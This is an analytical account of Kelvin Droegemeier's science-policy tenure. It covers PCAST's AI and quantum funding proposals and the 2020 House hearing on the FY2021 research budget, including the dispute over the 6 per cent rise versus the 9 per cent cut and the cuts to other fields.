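PCAST expected American companies to be spending more than $100 billion a year on AI research within five years. Even after a tenfold rise, federal funding would be less than a tenth of that, so PCAST proposed spending it partly on problems such as AI that learns from less data, trustworthy AI, security and privacy. For quantum computing, it expected companies to spend $2 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year. The administration was proposing about $860 million a year for quantum science as a whole by 2022. Federal money therefore appears to have mattered much more to quantum science than to AI, although the two quantum figures do not cover quite the same research.

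The proposed institutes closely resembled the alpha institutes of Droegemeier's first speech. Both were compared with Bell Labs and had easier intellectual property terms. The main difference was that the Department of Energy would run the proposed institutes. PCAST later published a separate report on them.

The council was less specific about foreign talent. Gil had stressed the need to attract and keep the world's best researchers, and the National Science Board's leaders had warned of a steep fall in student visas. But Schwarber found no specific measures in the council's report to attract foreign students and scholars. The report therefore lacked practical steps to support the openness that Droegemeier wanted to balance with protection.

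Droegemeier promised the council that the report would not "sit on a shelf". Outside critics mostly wanted more money. VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding* called the AI target conservative and compared it with a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for $25 billion by 2025. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later asked for $32 billion a year by 2026, as Schwarber reported. Both bodies, like PCAST, accepted that AI deserved priority and were arguing about how much to spend on it.

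### Remarks on AI's risks and regulation

Droegemeier's talks and interviews contain little about AI's risks. His fullest statement on them came in written replies to senators before he took office. Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, asked whether he would support legislation to create a federal advisory committee on AI. Droegemeier did not say yes or no. He wrote that AI advances should reach the market "free from undue barriers", and that public trust was crucial to American leadership. He also wanted respect for individual rights to be part of AI development around the world.

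In the same reply, he made his most specific proposal, that OSTP could make trustworthiness and the reduction of algorithmic bias priorities for every agency that studied or used AI. He pointed to NSF research on bias and to a Pentagon programme on systems that can explain their decisions. He did not say which barriers were undue, or whether an agency should stop using a system that proved biased.

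As director he spoke more briefly, saying in a late 2019 profile in The Hill, *Staying ahead of the storm*, that the main thing was "making sure our principles lead the world" in fields such as AI. The quotation does not include the principles. He then compared research policy to football, where a strong defence does not win games.

Other people raised the subject at PCAST. In February 2020 members discussed the safety, security and privacy of AI as conditions for public acceptance, according to PCAST's February *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020). In June Gil proposed standards for trustworthy AI and "precision regulations", with NIST perhaps taking the lead, and the council adopted the recommendations. At that meeting another member, Abraham Loeb, said that scientists and engineers should learn to think about the ethics of new technologies. He mentioned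 phone apps that track people and asked whether computers should make life-and-death medical decisions. Droegemeier agreed and said that Kratsios had worked hard on ethical principles for AI with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and that the United States had joined the Global Partnership on AI. The minutes record no answer from him on either of Loeb's examples.

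## The case for AI and quantum money in Congress, 2020

On 27 February 2020 Droegemeier appeared before the House Science Committee to defend the president's budget request for fiscal year 2021, which would begin that October. Until then he had mostly argued for AI and quantum science in general terms. The request gave specific amounts, which members could compare with its proposals for the rest of American science. The hearing transcript, *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (House Science Committee, 2021), records no member objecting to more spending on AI or quantum science, and the dispute was about cuts to nearly all other research.

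### "Innovation force multipliers"

Droegemeier made the case most clearly in his written testimony, *The President's FY 2021 Budget Request for Research & Development* (Droegemeier, 2020). He wrote that AI and quantum science were relevant to almost all research, including medicine, and called them potential "innovation force multipliers", borrowing a military term for something that makes the same troops more effective. His point was that better computing helps chemists, doctors and farmers as well as computer scientists, so money spent on it should go further than money spent on any one of their fields.

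This gave him a rule for choosing between fields, which was to favour research that helps other research. His interviews in spring 2019 had lacked such a rule. It is sensible, but he offered no way to measure the effect, and statistics or laboratory instruments might also qualify. In the same testimony he used "force multipliers" for partnerships, and at the hearing he claimed a similar effect for a new weather-modelling centre. The rule also fits awkwardly with the budget he was defending, because AI can do less for biology or climate science if those fields have less money to collect data and run experiments.

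His main example for quantum science was an October 2019 result from Google, whose researchers reportedly used a quantum computer to perform a calculation that no standard computer could. He pointed out that they had worked with a NASA research centre and Oak Ridge National Laboratory and built on federally funded research. This is good evidence that early public money matters, though it does not show how much is enough.

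The administration promised to double federal spending on quantum science and on AI research outside defence by 2022. For 2021, Droegemeier listed these main sums:

- The NSF would spend more than $830 million on AI, over 70 per cent more than in the previous year's request, and $210 million on quantum science, twice as much as before.
- The Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the research at the national laboratories, would spend $125 million on AI, an increase of $54 million, and $237 million on quantum science.
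- The Agriculture Department would get another $100 million for research grants covering AI, robotics and food manufacturing. NIST would get another $25 million for AI, and the National Institutes of Health $50 million to study chronic diseases with AI and related methods.

Other accounts give slightly different figures for the NSF. The budget's research chapter, the White House's *Research and Development* (2020), gives "over $850 million" for AI. *Briefing Book for NAML Meeting*, which Widder and Thompson (2020) wrote for an association of marine laboratories, gives $868 million for AI and $226 million for quantum science. The gap may be partly due to education, which Widder and Thompson include in their description of the AI money, while Droegemeier's description covers research and new institutes.

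Next TV's *Trump Budget Doubles AI Investment* reported that the plan would put $2 billion into AI and $860 million into quantum science "over the next two years". These are more likely the annual amounts the administration wanted to reach by 2022, since $2 billion is about twice what was already going to AI outside defence. Even then, the two amounts together would equal only 2 per cent of the whole research request for 2021.

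### Six per cent up or nine per cent down

The request for all federal research and development was $142.2 billion. Droegemeier told the committee that this was a "significant 6 percent increase" over the president's budget for 2020. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the committee, called the figure "a creative use of math" and said the request was a 9 percent cut.

Both percentages are correct. In March 2019, Trump asked for $134.1 billion for 2020, according to that year's budget chapter from the White House (2019). Congress rejected the request and provided about $156 billion, nearly $22 billion more. The new request fell between the two amounts, so it was higher than Trump's previous request but lower than the agencies' existing funding.

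| Compared with | Amount | Change in the 2021 request |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's request for 2020 | $134.1 billion | up $8.1 billion (6 per cent) |
| Estimated spending in 2020 | $156.0 billion | down $13.8 billion (9 per cent) |
| Actual spending in 2019 | $140.1 billion | up $2.1 billion (1.5 per cent) |

The administration was open about its comparison. A White House fact sheet described the 6 per cent as an increase "over his FY 2020 budget", and the budget's research chapter printed the 9 per cent fall in its tables. But Congress had never agreed to the $134.1 billion in the FY 2020 budget, so the 6 per cent shows that Trump was proposing a smaller cut than the year before. Johnson's figure is the one that shows whether American researchers would have more money.

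Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, compared the claim to a boss who halves someone's salary, then gives a 6 per cent raise and expects praise. The comparison exaggerates the cut but describes the method accurately. In the administration's favour, Congress had raised research spending by about 11 per cent in a single year, and the request would have returned it to slightly above its 2019 level, before inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020) put the cut at 8.8 per cent, or 10.6 per cent after inflation, and found that Veterans Affairs was the only agency whose research budget would grow.

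Droegemeier also measured the AI increases against the previous request, but for AI the choice of baseline made little difference. Widder and Thompson compared the NSF's plans with its actual 2019 spending and found that spending on AI would rise by $403 million, or nearly 87 per cent, and that spending on quantum science would more than double.

### What would shrink

Johnson said that she "of course" supported the AI and quantum increases, but she objected that larger cuts to the NSF's other research and to education would leave the agency's budget 6.5 per cent smaller. The NSF would lose $537 million from its 2020 budget while spending over $500 million more on AI and quantum science than it had in 2019.

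Widder and Thompson looked at which fields would have to be cut, using 2019 as the base because the NSF had not yet published its detailed plan for 2020. Funding for biology would fall by 10 per cent, for the geosciences by almost 14 per cent, and for mathematics and the physical sciences by almost 3 per cent. Atmospheric science, Droegemeier's own field, would lose almost 23 per cent, although a one-off payment for a research centre in 2019 accounted for much of that.

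The NSF's computing directorate would grow by only about 8 per cent, far too little to account for another $403 million for AI. Most of the AI increase therefore had to come from redirecting work within the directorates, or from counting more of their existing work as AI. It is also hard to say how much of the increase would have paid for new research, because AI work is difficult to count, as Droegemeier had told the AAAS a year earlier.

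The Energy Department's Office of Science faced a larger loss: its research funding would fall by nearly $1.2 billion, or 17 per cent, many times the increases for AI and quantum science. Cunliff (2020), in *Trump Budget Would Slam the Brakes on Energy Innovation*, reported a further cut of more than 44 per cent to the department's applied energy programmes, the largest in a single year. Yet Droegemeier told the committee that the national laboratories were a "crown jewel" that set the United States apart from countries investing heavily in AI and quantum science. Nextgov's *WH budget shifts R&D focus to quantum, AI* (2020) opened its account of the hearing with his praise for the department's role in AI.

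Johnson also listed cuts to programmes that train scientists and engineers, including one of nearly 70 per cent for colleges that serve Hispanic students, and asked how these fitted with a plan to build new industries. Droegemeier replied that the government already spent about $2.9 billion a year on some 160 education programmes that did not coordinate. Better coordination might well get more from that money, but he did not explain why it required cutting these programmes in particular. The request did include another $50 million for training in AI and quantum science at the NSF, aimed partly at community colleges and institutions that serve minority students.

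Outside analysts mostly shared Johnson's view. The Task Force on American Innovation (2020), a coalition of companies, universities and professional societies, praised the administration's priorities but said that the budget did not fully fund "our innovation economy". The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2020), which Droegemeier had addressed two months before the budget's release, called the request "a severe disappointment for science".

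Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber (2020) wrote in *Trump Seeks Familiar Science Cuts, Favors 'Future' Industries* that Trump's budget proposal largely repeated earlier ones, with a stronger emphasis on AI and quantum science. "Trump is being Trump," the physicist Michael Lubell said in Scientific American's *NASA Soars and Others Plummet in Trump's Budget Proposal* (2020). The article noted that Congress had repeatedly refused such cuts to science and raised spending instead.

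### Droegemeier's answers

Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, praised the plan to double AI and quantum spending as one of several "bold proposals" but did not defend the overall cut. He reminded members that the request only started the process and that Congress would decide, and he promoted his own bill to double basic research over ten years. In effect, he and the Democratic chairwoman both wanted a larger research budget than the one requested.

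Droegemeier defended the cuts mainly as a matter of priorities. When Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked how reducing federal research would improve innovation, he said, "We really put our eggs in the priorities which are AI and quantum", and also named nuclear energy and other activities. He repeated his argument that federal money was only part of the nation's research funding. He told another member that, with partners from companies and nonprofits, a smaller federal budget for ocean science did not have to mean less ocean research.

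Tonko used the partnership argument against the cuts, saying that if federal money attracts private money, cutting it gives up some of the private money too. Droegemeier answered by returning to priorities. Who was right depends on the field. A foundation with its own research ships may continue its work when the government withdraws, but a company that relies on public research would have less to build on. Droegemeier offered no evidence that partners were ready to replace the money in the fields that would lose most.

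Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, made a related point about ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that funds risky energy technologies and that Trump wanted to abolish. Lipinski said Congress had created it "because there are things that the private sector will not invest in". Droegemeier said "Right" and did not defend the abolition. He had taken a similar position in his written testimony, writing that the government should invest particularly where "little or no commercial incentive exists". By that standard, ARPA-E had a stronger claim to federal money than much of AI, in which companies were already investing heavily.

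Droegemeier gave a firmer answer to Casten, who complained that the budget neglected putting new technology to use. He said industry paid for 85 per cent of experimental development and the government for 13 per cent, which seemed to him "the right balance" because the government's job was basic research. But the budget request also cut basic research by $2.8 billion, or 6 per cent.

The most practical objection came from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who had spent 23 years at Fermilab, a national laboratory. Foster argued that the proposed cuts did harm even if Congress reversed them, contrary to what members often assumed. He said agencies that have to plan for shrinking budgets do not prepare new projects, so they may spend the money badly when Congress gives them more. Droegemeier replied that agencies knew what Congress usually gave them and planned for that as well.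 Foster, who like Droegemeier produced no documents, said people in the agencies had told him otherwise and were preparing for cuts of 50 or 80 per cent. Droegemeier conceded that nobody was planning for a doubled budget, but maintained that agencies would not be "caught flat-footed".

### Climate research and AI

Johnson asked Droegemeier why he wanted more climate research while the administration proposed to cut it. Her examples included a 54 per cent cut to the Energy Department's atmospheric research programme and a 40 per cent cut to the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He accepted that greenhouse gases were increasing and surface temperatures were rising with them, and said even very simple models showed this. In his view, scientists lacked detail, such as the rate of warming and its effects on particular regions.

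He argued that the government had already paid to build good climate models and now needed faster computers to run them. The models divide the atmosphere into pieces too large to capture clouds and rainfall properly. They also use only 4 to 5 per cent of a computer's theoretical peak performance, he told Lipinski, compared with 70 to 80 per cent when he did such work himself. He also suggested AI could help.

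Droegemeier knew the subject well, and his point about computers was sound, but it did not answer Johnson's question. He said himself that the models also needed "improvements of physics using real data", and a faster computer does not collect data. When Lipinski asked whether the administration would fund Aurora, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory, Droegemeier said he believed so but would have to check the budget.

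He spoke longest about AI when Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked what part the Energy Department should play in it. Droegemeier described Frontier, a computer designed around AI and due at Oak Ridge in about two years, and said the laboratories were already using AI for cancer screening. Their computers were also simulating the new coronavirus and possible vaccines. He added that the public had to trust AI systems and, citing the military, that people must be able to turn a system off if they see a problem. Droegemeier replied "I love it" when Weber called this a long way of saying that he was in favour.

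Bordelon (2020) writes in *As White House fixates on China threats, other research priorities languish* that the Chinese government had invested in both of the favoured fields, AI and quantum. Rivalry with China helps to explain why the administration chose them, but it provides little evidence about whether the fields facing proposed cuts were less valuable.

### What Congress did

Congress had not finished its spending laws when the fiscal year began. The Congressional Research Service reported that by 17 December 2020 the House had passed ten of the twelve annual bills and the Senate had passed none, and that a temporary law had kept most agencies running into that month.

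The NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, later estimated federal research funding for 2021 at $165.6 billion, 2.6 per cent less than in 2020 (*Sizable Growth in Federal Budget Authority for R&D*, 2022). Its totals are higher than the budget office's, so only the percentages can be compared, and only roughly. They suggest that Congress rejected most of the proposed 9 per cent cut. The fall in 2021 followed a 13.3 per cent rise in 2020.

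The promise to double AI and quantum spending depended on two budgets, and the Trump administration had the chance to propose only the first. Its 2021 request sought increases of more than 70 per cent for AI at the NSF and more than 50 per cent for quantum science across the main agencies. The second budget fell to the Biden administration and a new Congress.

Legislators took up the same target when drafting the annual defence act. Schwarber reported that an earlier version directed OSTP to plan for annual non-defence spending on AI and quantum science to double by 2022, and for spending on all the Industries of the Future to reach $10 billion a year by 2025. Congress would still have had to provide the money for such a plan.

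Section 9412 of the final act is headed "Industries of the future", according to *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It requires OSTP to report to Congress on federal investment in these industries. It also creates a coordination council that includes the heads of the government's committees on AI, advanced manufacturing and quantum science, according to *CIV*, a summary on the forum site GreaterWrong. The section expires on 1 January 2027. Trump, who had introduced the label, vetoed the whole defence act, but Congress overrode him (Towell, 2021, *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*).
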